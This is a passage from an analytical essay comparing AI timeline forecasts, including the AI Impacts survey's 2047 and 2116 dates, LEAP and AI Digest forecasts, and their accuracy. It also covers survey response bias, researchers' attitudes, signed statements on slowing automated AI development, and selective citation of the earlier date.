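| Demis Hassabis | AI with all human cognitive abilities | About 2030–2035 | August 2025 |

The year 2047 appears twice in the table, for HLMI in the AI Impacts survey and for AGI among LEAP's superforecasters, but this does not mean that two independent groups reached the same answer. Only HLMI includes physical work, so two groups with the same opinions about AI should normally give an earlier date for AGI. LEAP's date also leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century.

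Other differences work in the opposite direction. HLMI exists as soon as the machines do, while LEAP's event has to wait until a company sells the system and most of the panel accepts that it qualifies. Leaving aside the conditions on each forecast, someone could convert one date into the other with

T(HLMI) = T(LEAP) − (delay before sale and agreement) + (extra time for physical work).

If the delay is three years and machines need another ten years to master physical work, a LEAP date of 2047 corresponds to HLMI in 2054. Someone who expects robots to improve quickly would get an earlier year. Neither group answered the questions needed for this conversion, so the matching years are not evidence of agreement.

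Forecasts can also give different dates without disagreeing, if they are about different events. A researcher might expect AI to take over AI research in 2028 but reliable robots for every manual job to take until 2045. She would seem to agree with the AI Futures Project on one question and with the AI Impacts survey on the other. Mowshowitz lists several other events that people mean when they discuss "timelines", from an effect on the physical world to the point when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. For a planner, the most useful forecast is the one whose event would affect the decision. LEAP's date, for example, matters more to a college that trains accountants than to one that trains electricians.

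### Which forecasters have been more accurate

Todd's October 2026 review of forecasts made over the previous 18 months is the most direct comparison of the groups. Company leaders were the most accurate, AI experts came next, and superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. He suggests that someone who took the leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

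The table compares some of the forecasts behind this debate with what happened. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems, and FrontierMath is a set of hard math problems. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that AI can complete with a given success rate (here 80%), measured by how long the task would take a human expert.

| Forecast | Forecasters | Predicted | Outcome |
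|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
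| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard problems), 2026 | LEAP median expert | 14% | At least 33% |
| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP median expert | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

LEAP's members forecast too little progress on the first two subjects. Todd's forecast of 32% for FrontierMath was higher than most of the panel's, but AI had already reached 40% a year before his deadline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and to reach 33% only by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. Todd gives a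 higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025, though he had forecast only 23% for the end of 2026.

A reader's comment on the institute's post notes that the set had only 15 hard problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five of them. If the 53% comes from a set of the same size, it means eight problems, and the experts' 14% means about two. The experts clearly underestimated the models, but with so few problems, one extra solution changes the score by almost seven points.

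Todd thinks he and others went wrong partly by assuming that scores would keep rising by the same number of points. If a score rises from 5% to 10% in six months, adding five points every six months gives 20% a year later, whereas doubling every six months gives 40%. He also hesitated to assume that the faster progress since 2024 would last.

AI Digest's forecasters were less eminent than LEAP's experts but predicted FrontierMath scores much more accurately. Of the 73% who reported some professional or academic experience in AI, four-fifths had five years or less. They forecast only one year ahead, and many could see that OpenAI's new model o3 had just raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI judged their median forecasts for the survey's five benchmarks mostly right, apart from a large underestimate on cybersecurity.

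The forecasters greatly underestimated revenue, even though they expected HLMI unusually soon. The questionnaire gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, as the more optimistic forecasters might have done, still gives only $19.2 billion. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, also underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The forecasters' caution therefore extended beyond work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming.

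One reason to be careful with Todd's ranking is that it covers a single short period of fast progress. Another is that many of his questions concern benchmarks whose scores started near zero, so almost any surprise would be a rise. Todd also has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and his review is largely a reply to critics who accused him of believing company hype. In its favour, he reports his own failures, including a forecast of only a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous unsolved mathematical problem by December 2027.

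Todd mostly compares central forecasts with outcomes. A formal comparison would also account for how confident the forecasters were. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Todd's 7% scores (1 − 0.07)², or 0.86, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Average scores over many questions could show which group forecasts best. Company leaders would be hard to include because they seldom give probabilities.

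The leaders do worse on a stricter test. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions, which was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures include predictions by Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, by Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The Ledger chooses "the loudest" predictions and has settled very few of them, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about leaders in general. The two reviews are also compatible, because a leader whose predictions always come true six months late fails every test with a fixed deadline but may still be closer to the truth than an expert whose predictions are off by four years.

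The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and in July they raised this to about 75%. The 65% figure is an average over categories of prediction. In the same original grading, the mean over individual predictions was already 75%, and the median was 84%. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario, which is possible even if progress on most measures is behind it.

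Even a reliable ranking of past forecasts might not hold for future ones. Superforecasters expected some of the slowest progress in Todd's review, but in LEAP's eighth wave they expected faster progress than the experts did. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. All three groups probably underestimated near-term progress again. They expected a time horizon of three to four hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a result of three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open.

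### Problems that the other forecasts share with the surveys

LEAP's forecasts depend on wording too. In its first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then predicted what percentage of LEAP's panelists would say, at that time, that each description best matched reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute at first reported this as a 23% chance that rapid progress would occur.

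Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may give her an 80% or 95% chance of winning the election. Similarly, a panelist could be certain that 23% of colleagues would choose rapid progress, and therefore certain that most would not.

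Bouchard's first complaint was about the choice of scenarios, none of which had AI barely improving. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Bouchard notes that Metaculus did not expect comparable household robots until mid-2032, so the "slow" scenario may have been faster than a forecast from a site known for early dates. Options like these can influence what people think is normal.

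Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so the slow option also covered anything slower. He defended asking panelists to predict their colleagues' votes as a way to reward accuracy when no simple fact would settle the question. But he agreed that the institute should have described the results more carefully, and by early December 2025 it had corrected the description to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress. Murphy also mentioned that some people, unlike Bouchard, thought the slow scenario had already happened, so part of the disagreement is about what AI can do now.

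The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids the main error, because panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree. But the panel is still the judge, and its members may apply the definition more strictly as AI improves. Forecasters in an earlier tournament, which ended in October 2022, instead estimated when one person, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, would affirm that AGI exists.

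Grace and colleagues cite another study by the institute, in which the answer format had an extreme effect, as a warning about their own results. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as one chance in some number, after seeing examples such as the risk of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. The first median is 750,000 times the second. Murphy attributes this to the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities, and says that LEAP tests how its own questions affect the answers. He is right that the middle of a forecast should be more stable than estimates of very small probabilities. Still, the formats in the AI Impacts surveys gave dates 17 years apart at the 50% point, so LEAP's date of 2050 could also move if panelists answered in another format.

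Combining the sources does not remove these problems, partly because the sources overlap. Todd is both a LEAP panelist and a judge of its forecasts. Lifland co-founded AI Digest, and Epoch AI wrote its review of AI Digest's survey with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most forecasters also watch the same benchmarks and read METR's reports. 80,000 Hours found that all five groups of forecasters it reviewed had moved their dates earlier in recent years, and it considered none of the groups especially reliable.

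A planner who averages the dates from the AI Impacts survey, LEAP, Metaculus and the AI Futures Project should first adjust them to refer to the same event. The planner should also keep a range nearly as wide as for a single forecast, because the forecasts' errors may be correlated. If the correlation between each pair is 0.5, the four forecasts together are only as informative as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 1.6, independent ones.

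## The surveys as a measure of what the field believes

A survey directly records what its respondents say they expect and is only indirect evidence of when HLMI will arrive. The AI Impacts dates can therefore also serve as a record of AI researchers' opinions, which could be worth having even if every date turned out to be wrong.

### Why expectations matter even when they are wrong

People act on their expectations about AI whether or not those expectations are correct. A student who thinks machines will soon do most research may choose a different career, a laboratory director may hire for a different project, an investor may pay for a data centre, and a minister may bring forward a law. Anyone who wants to know what the field will do next can therefore learn something from the survey even if HLMI is a century away.

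Sociologists have studied such effects in many technologies. In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente describe expectations as part of how a technology gets made. Expectations attract money and allies, and give people a reason to work on one design instead of another. Van Lente had earlier traced how a promise can turn into an obligation. Once enough people accept that a technology will reach a certain level, engineers and funders treat that level as a target, and a company that ignores it risks falling behind. Chip makers and their suppliers, for example, planned around Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, and this helped to make it come true.

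Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) that AI researchers' attitudes give insight into "potential research priorities in the field". For example, if most researchers thought human-level AI was a lifetime away, few would be likely to spend their careers on making it safe.

Some surveys are useful for showing what researchers believe, even if those beliefs are wrong. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China which risks they see and which remedies they favour. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but says experts in the two countries might agree unexpectedly. A negotiator needs to know what the other side's experts think. AI Impacts gives a similar reason for publishing researchers' guesses about the dangers of AI. People had often assumed that nobody who works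 in AI worries about it threatening humanity, and a survey can refute that assumption.

### What changed between 2022 and 2023

The 13-year fall in the HLMI date, from 2060 to 2047, is the change that most needs explaining. Chance is an unlikely cause, because Grace and colleagues found a difference with p = 0.0001 among respondents who named years. The remaining explanations are new evidence, a change of mood after ChatGPT, and a change in who answered the survey.

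Why the answers changed matters differently to forecasters and sociologists. A forecaster should follow the researchers only if they had learned something about AI. To a sociologist, a change of mood is just as real, because people who are excited or alarmed also change jobs and write grant applications. A change in who was sampled would mislead both, since the field's opinion might not have moved at all.

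There is fairly good evidence that a change in the sample did not cause the fall in the HLMI date. The added venues made almost no difference to the date, and the response rates were similar, at about 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Known differences between groups of researchers are also too small to explain the fall. Respondents who were undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so even if their share of the sample had grown by 20 percentage points, the average would have moved by only about two years.

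But these comparisons cannot show whether any individual changed their mind. Newcomers to the field who expected HLMI early could have shifted the average while everyone else kept the same date.

A panel survey, which questions the same people again, can tell these apart. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to the earlier answers. Among those 49 people, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. Over the same period, the date from fresh samples moved only from 2058 to 2060, so the field looked stable while the panel members seemed to be growing more doubtful. With only 49 people, the panel's shift was not statistically significant.

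The wording may also have hidden a change in the fresh samples. The panel saw the original definition of HLMI, but the new respondents in 2019 saw an easier one, which required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An easier definition should have produced an earlier date. The date was slightly later instead, which suggests that opinion outside the panel had also shifted toward later dates.

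No such panel covers the change from 2022 to 2023, but other answers help show whether it came from mood or evidence. General excitement should have shifted many beliefs about AI at once, but several hardly moved. The share of respondents who said progress in their area had sped up while they worked in it was 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023, below the 67% of 2016. In both years, the median respondent gave about even odds that the following argument was right: if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster stayed at 5%, and the forecast date for AI proving publishable theorems moved eight years later.

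New evidence about AI's abilities doesn't fully explain the change in the HLMI date either, because it should have brought the milestone dates forward too, and they moved by only a year on average. Researchers may have learned less from ChatGPT about any single task than about how many different tasks one system could handle. Since HLMI requires AI to do every task, this could bring its date forward without much affecting the date for folding laundry. Testing this guess would require asking researchers in a survey why they changed their dates.

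Surveying the same people often would also help show whether excitement moved the dates. If expected dates moved closer in the weeks after a famous product release and later drifted back, excitement would be the more likely cause. LEAP now questions a panel every month, but it began too late to record the effect of ChatGPT. An experiment could show a random half of respondents a page of recent results before asking for a date. Researchers who already knew the results should give much the same date with or without the page, so a large difference would suggest that many answers depend on what people have just been thinking about. Expected dates seem to have moved closer again in the 2024 survey, about two years after ChatGPT's release, which is a little evidence against a passing mood.

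### Who answers

A measure of the field's opinion needs a representative sample. AI Impacts defends its sample by comparing its 15% response rate with the 4% it reports for a larger survey by University College London (UCL). But AI Impacts is judging a rival survey, and the two percentages measure different things.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the UCL survey with a response rate of 7.6%, the share of invited people who started the questionnaire. The 4% figure matches the share whose answers the team analysed, after excluding incomplete questionnaires and people who had not given consent.

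| | AI Impacts 2023 | UCL 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Started or gave any answer | 15% | 7.6% |
| Reached the end | 14% | 5.3% |
| Responses reported | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Payment | $50 | None |

On the closest comparison, the AI Impacts rate is still two to three times as high. That matters less than it seems. If r is the response rate, the error from missing people is

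(1 − r) × (average among those who answered − average among those who did not).

If 40% of the people who answer a survey hold some opinion and 30% of those who don't answer hold it, the survey overstates support for the opinion by 8.5 percentage points at a 15% response rate and by 9.6 points at a 4% rate. At both rates, most of the field has not answered, so the accuracy of the result depends on whether those people think differently from the ones who did.

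AI Impacts reports more evidence on this than UCL does. It looked up details of many people who did not reply and found that women took part at about two-thirds of the usual rate, and people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates at 84% of it. Because those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI earlier, the survey's date would have been slightly earlier if more of them had taken part. In 2022 AI Impacts also tried different combinations of logos on its invitations while looking for ways to raise the response rate. All the combinations got similar rates, which is some evidence that links to organisations concerned about AI risk did not attract many sympathisers, although AI Impacts says this was not a careful experiment.

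Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that a bias of this kind may have tilted the 2023 survey towards an alarmist view. AI Impacts replies that the median chance of extinction or a similar disaster is still 5% among respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very capable machines. This is a good answer about risk but a weaker one about dates, because people can also answer a survey about AI's future out of enthusiasm. AI Impacts suggests testing for the bias more directly by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents give different answers.

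The surveys also define the field differently. AI Impacts invites authors from six selective venues. O'Donovan and colleagues randomly selected people with papers on the online archive arXiv, so their sample includes scientists who apply AI to other subjects and social scientists who study AI. About 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, too, respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics.

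If expectations matter because they steer the technology, some researchers' expectations may matter more than others'. Suppose 5% of researchers work at the leading AI companies and expect HLMI in 2032, while the other 95% expect it in 2050. The average is 2049, but the companies will hire and build according to the earlier date. A survey that weights a doctoral student and a chief scientist equally can measure the average opinion perfectly and still be a poor guide to where the money will go.

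### Asking about attitudes instead of dates

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL chose not to ask for dates. They argue that surveys of predictions treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. They wanted to find out whether the public debate, which a few powerful voices dominate, represented researchers' views. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team adds that the value of the answers lay in showing how people close to the technology see its risks, "not in their predictive power".

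Researchers answered between 20 June and 22 July 2024. Of these, 87% thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey. Among the researchers, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The questionnaire did not define AGI or set a time limit, so people who expected it in 2030 and people who expected it in 2300 could both agree. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour.

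Another question in the UCL survey was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). These answers are compatible with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The AI Impacts questions were about how likely such outcomes are, and a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening.

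O'Donovan and colleagues also found some support for the idea that expectations affect what people want. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to favour developing AI as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who disagreed) and less likely to name hype (2%, compared with 10%). The survey cannot show whether the belief or the preference came first, since enthusiasts may believe AGI is inevitable because they want it. These answers also do not show what the researchers do at work.

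In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) polled its members about methods. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% of the 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, and 77% prioritized an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. The first result does not necessarily imply a late date, because a researcher who thinks current methods will fail may still expect a better one within five years, and "current approaches" change quickly. The poll is more useful as a sign of where researchers think the field should look, since people who doubt that scaling is enough have a reason to work on something else.

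Interviews can show how researchers reason, which these percentages do not. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Most expected AI to become good at coding first and then gradually take over AI research. They disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies were.

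Field and colleagues also report that 20 of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That share can't be taken as an estimate for the whole field, because the team found many of the 182 people it invited by searching for work on self-improving AI, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations. The difference between company and university researchers is more informative, although it is based on only seven current company researchers, four former ones and nine academics. If it holds more widely, a survey with mostly academic respondents will understate how seriously the people building the most advanced systems take rapid acceleration.

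The division also complicates a claim that O'Donovan and colleagues rely on. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a "certainty trough", in which the people who make a technology are less sure about it than people one step removed, such as its users and promoters. O'Donovan and colleagues think AI fits this pattern, and that it looks more impressive to people further from the research. In the interviews, however, the people closest to the most advanced systems were less sceptical than the others. They may know more, or have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. Working in industry does not always reduce scepticism, since people in firms were more likely than others in the UCL survey to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%).

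Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This doesn't show that opinion has hardened since 2024, when four in ten opposed the fastest possible development, because someone can oppose maximum speed without wanting a slowdown. The comparison would also need samples drawn in a similar way. The new survey shows that a group of researchers wants to slow or stop development, but readers can't tell how common that opinion is in the field without knowing how many people were invited, how the organisers chose them and how many replied.

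### Signed statements

Researchers also make their beliefs public by signing statements. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. When it appeared on 28 July, it had 1,134 signatories, all from companies building the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The number later rose to 1,171.

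The statement has more than a thousand signatures, but unlike a survey, it doesn't record the people who disagreed. It doesn't show how many employees saw it and declined, so nobody can calculate what percentage agreed. The signatures would represent about 23% of those who considered signing if there were 5,000 of them, and 90% if there were 1,300. Those who did not sign may have opposed the request, disliked the wording, worried about their employer or never opened the email.

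People who sign the same text can also hold quite different beliefs, which a questionnaire could have separated. The text gives no date and says only that the leading companies believe they "could be close" to automating AI research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that some signatories went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that improves AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depends on slowing the race. Christian Ryan of Anthropic stressed that an American-backed effort would protect the liberties of the free world.

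Signing is also an attempt to change what others believe. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. This matters because, according to the statement, each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. A company could learn from an anonymous survey that many researchers elsewhere are worried, but only from public signatures that its rivals' leaders are. The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, whose expectations affect far more spending than the average survey respondent's.

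Signatures are public, so others can read them as strategy. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has called the appeal a "Cold War tactic". An anonymous survey respondent has less to gain from exaggerating. Campaigners can also choose whose names to collect. The summary of the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) begins with "Experts agree". The signatures are evidence that those particular experts agree, but only a sample chosen without regard to opinion could show whether experts in general do.

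### Whether the beliefs are settled enough to matter

The dates depend on how the question is worded, which is a problem for using the surveys to measure what researchers believe as well as for forecasting. If researchers make up a date when a questionnaire asks for one, they cannot have been acting on it beforehand. Only about one respondent in 13 had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, so for most of the others 2047 may be a reaction to the question that has little connection to how they choose their work.

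A researcher with no year in mind may still feel that human-level AI is close enough to affect her career, and that feeling may be what changed between 2022 and 2023. If so, the direction of a change in the forecasts is more meaningful than the year they give. AI Impacts could find out whether these beliefs affect researchers' decisions by asking about choices such as changing topic or employer because of when they expect HLMI.

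Private beliefs may also be the wrong thing to measure. Van Lente and his colleagues study expectations that are largely public, which people have to respond to whether or not they share them. A researcher who privately expects HLMI in 2080 may still write a proposal to suit a funder who expects it in 2040, and an anonymous survey would record 2080. Once the pooled date is published, though, it becomes one of the public expectations that funders and researchers respond to, so the survey can influence the opinions it measures.

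### Using sociology to dismiss a warning

Even when read as opinion, the dates are evidence about the world. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that HLMI will arrive within 20 years. She thinks there is a 60% chance that researchers' dates would move much earlier if HLMI were that close, and a 40% chance if it were not, because moods change too. After seeing such a shift, she should raise her estimate from 30% to about 39%. The shift would provide no evidence only if researchers' opinions were completely unrelated to the state of AI.

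Beliefs about when HLMI will arrive can also change when it arrives. If investors and researchers expect it soon, they may bring it closer by putting in more money and effort, as chip makers did with Moore's law. The same expectation could also delay HLMI by frightening companies and governments into slowing development. So a forecaster has reason to study the field's opinions even if she thinks researchers are poor forecasters, although she would have to judge which effect is stronger.

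A belief may be true whatever led researchers to hold it. An official who does not want to prepare for HLMI can say that the 2047 date reflects only the mood after ChatGPT, but the date may still be right. David Bloor argued that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. On that principle, anyone who attributes early dates to excitement and company money should also ask whether habit, professional caution or dislike of hype explains the late ones.

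O'Donovan and colleagues come close to using their own results in this one-sided way. They reject the idea that researchers have special access to the future, but they use the finding that existential risk is the greatest worry of 3% of researchers to counter the attention that AI safety gives it. They then recommend that policymakers work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. That recommendation makes sense if policy should follow what worries people now. But if researchers' opinions are not evidence about what AI will do, the small number who worry most about existential risk cannot show that the danger is small.

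## Why the earlier of two survey dates is usually the one quoted

The 2023 AI Impacts survey produced two dates for nearly the same event, so a writer can quote it accurately but one-sidedly. The pooled answers of researchers asked about every task gave a 50% chance by 2047, while the pooled answers of those asked about every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2116. Most writers who quote only one date choose 2047.

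### What the survey's own authors published

The first summary of the 2022 survey gave only the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so readers had only one date to quote. AI Impacts published the summary on 3 August 2022, the last day it accepted answers, and had not yet analysed the answers about full automation of labor (FAOL). It said so beside the headline figure and noted that the FAOL question had produced much later estimates in 2016. In a post for AI Impacts the next day, Katja Grace described the figure as "biasedly not including" the FAOL answers.

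Grace and colleagues put both dates from the 2023 survey in their abstract. In the January 2024 preprint, they even stressed the later one, writing that the forecast for occupations reached 50% "as late as 2116". But they didn't explain in either the preprint abstract or the journal abstract that the two definitions are nearly the same, or that different people answered the two questions. Someone who reads only the abstract could reasonably conclude that researchers expect machines to master every task first and every job 69 years later.

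Grace and colleagues treat the two questions as measures of the same thing when they describe the change since 2022. They write that researchers expected something like general human-level performance 13 to 48 years sooner, and a blog post by AI Impacts puts the change at "1-5 decades". These ranges cover the answers to both questions, but a careless reader could apply the 48-year change to the earlier date, 2047, although it was the FAOL date that moved by that much.

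### Which date later writers choose

In his 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Seven of them gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

If writers who quote a single date chose it by tossing a coin, all six would pick HLMI only once in 64 times. The preference is therefore probably real, although some of the writers may have copied each other. Its size is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to nearly 100% for the share of such articles that give only HLMI.

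Three of the six articles that quote only the HLMI date have catastrophic or existential risk in their titles, and an early date makes such risks seem more pressing. The other three are about law, people's willingness to use AI for self-improvement, and the prior assumptions of language models. Those topics give no obvious reason to want an early date, so habit may explain the preference just as well as motive does.

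Some later texts show how writers can lose or distort one of the dates even when they know about both. Catacora's *AI Experts Predict 50% Chance that AI Will Automate All Human Jobs* (2024) reported the preprint for business readers, and PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* covered the journal article in October 2025. A short blog entry, *Philosophy, technology, and the future of work*, also used the survey. The table compares these three with a research review and a career charity's explainer. The five texts are illustrations and cannot show how common each practice is.

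| Text | Main date | How it describes the event | Other date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | 2047 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2116, in the summary |
| 80,000 Hours | 2047 | AI does every task better or more cheaply than humans | No 50% date, only a 20% chance by 2079 |
| PYMNTS | 2047 | Human-level intelligence | 2116, in the body |
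| Catacora | 2116 | AI automates all human jobs | 2047, in the body |
| *Philosophy, technology, and the future of work* | 2116 | All human tasks become highly automatable | None |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, has the fullest account of the five. Its summary gives both dates, and a footnote gives the 69-year gap. However, the chapter on forecasting methods lists only 2047 among its key findings, so a reader who goes straight to that chapter sees only the earlier date.

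The review also misdescribes both questions. Its summary states that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The methods chapter then defines HLMI as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, a weaker definition taken from Müller and Bostrom's older survey. Both mistakes make the gap between the two dates look natural, because putting machines into every job should take much longer than matching a typical worker in most of them. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and its human authors say they corrected places where the models had "conflated distinct concepts", but they evidently missed these two. PYMNTS makes a similar mistake by attributing the 2116 date to a delay between machines becoming capable and society changing.

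80,000 Hours discusses the conflict between the two questions but understates it. It compares a 50% chance for tasks by 2047 with a 20% chance for occupations by 2079, a gap of 32 years. At a 50% chance for both, the gap is 69 years. The 2079 figure also doesn't match the published FAOL curve, which reaches 20% in 2051 in Adamczewski's comparison, possibly because the answers were pooled differently. The explainer's definition of HLMI is slightly wrong too, since HLMI requires machines to be both better and cheaper.

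### Reasons for preferring the earlier date

One argument for quoting the HLMI date is that more people answered that question (1,714, compared with 774 for FAOL). But AI Impacts decided how many people would see each question, and Grace and colleagues explain in the preprint that they based the group sizes partly on how important a question was and how useful a larger sample would be. If opinions were equally spread in both groups, the sampling error for HLMI would be about two-thirds of that for FAOL (√(774/1,714) ≈ 0.67). The larger sample makes the HLMI date a more precise estimate of what researchers think, but not a more accurate forecast.

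People who want to prepare for early arrival may choose the earlier date as a precaution. The survey's estimates of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037 are more useful for them. Precaution is a reason to act differently on a forecast, but it does not justify leaving out some of the answers. An engineer may design a bridge for a much heavier load than she expects, but she should still report the expected load correctly.

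HLMI also seems closer to what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI). RAND's review, for example, defines AGI primarily as systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, and calls HLMI a related idea. But FAOL is also about work, and doing "most" work is an easier standard than doing every task (HLMI) or every occupation (FAOL). 80,000 Hours argues that "all tasks" is the better guide to when AI might accelerate research, but when respondents were asked directly about the job of an AI researcher, they gave a later date than for HLMI.

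A better argument is that 2047 is close to other forecasts. Grace and colleagues list several judgment-based forecasts from around the time of their surveys, with median years from 2039 to 2060, and note that FAOL is later than all of them. This gives the HLMI date some support, although the forecasters may share errors and were not all predicting the same event. Forecasts from explicit models vary far more, and 2116 is not unusual among them. The article gives medians of 2052 for a model based on the brain's computing power and 2064 for one based on copying a brain in software. Two other models give dates after 2100, and another a date after 3000.

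Writers may also quote HLMI because earlier writers did, which makes their articles easier to compare. But AI Impacts has asked both questions since 2016, so writers can follow either date over time. The 2022 summary may have contributed to the habit, because it appeared before the FAOL analysis was ready. The HLMI trend is also easier to describe, because its date moved earlier each time over the first three surveys, while the FAOL date moved later and then earlier.

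The main argument for giving both dates is that the two questions define nearly the same thing, yet the answers imply waits of 24 and 93 years. A writer who quotes only one date leaves out half of an experiment and its clearest result, that the answers depend heavily on the wording. Using one question is reasonable when comparing surveys from different years, provided the writer names the question and doesn't present its date as the field's whole opinion.

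### Quoting only 2116

A sceptic could instead quote only 2116 to suggest that AI is far from doing people's jobs. This seems rare, but *Philosophy, technology, and the future of work* does it. It begins by claiming that AI will need a century before it can do most human jobs. It then gives 2116 as the date for "all human tasks", although the survey's date for tasks was 2047. It also replaces all jobs with most jobs and presents a 50% chance as a firm prediction.

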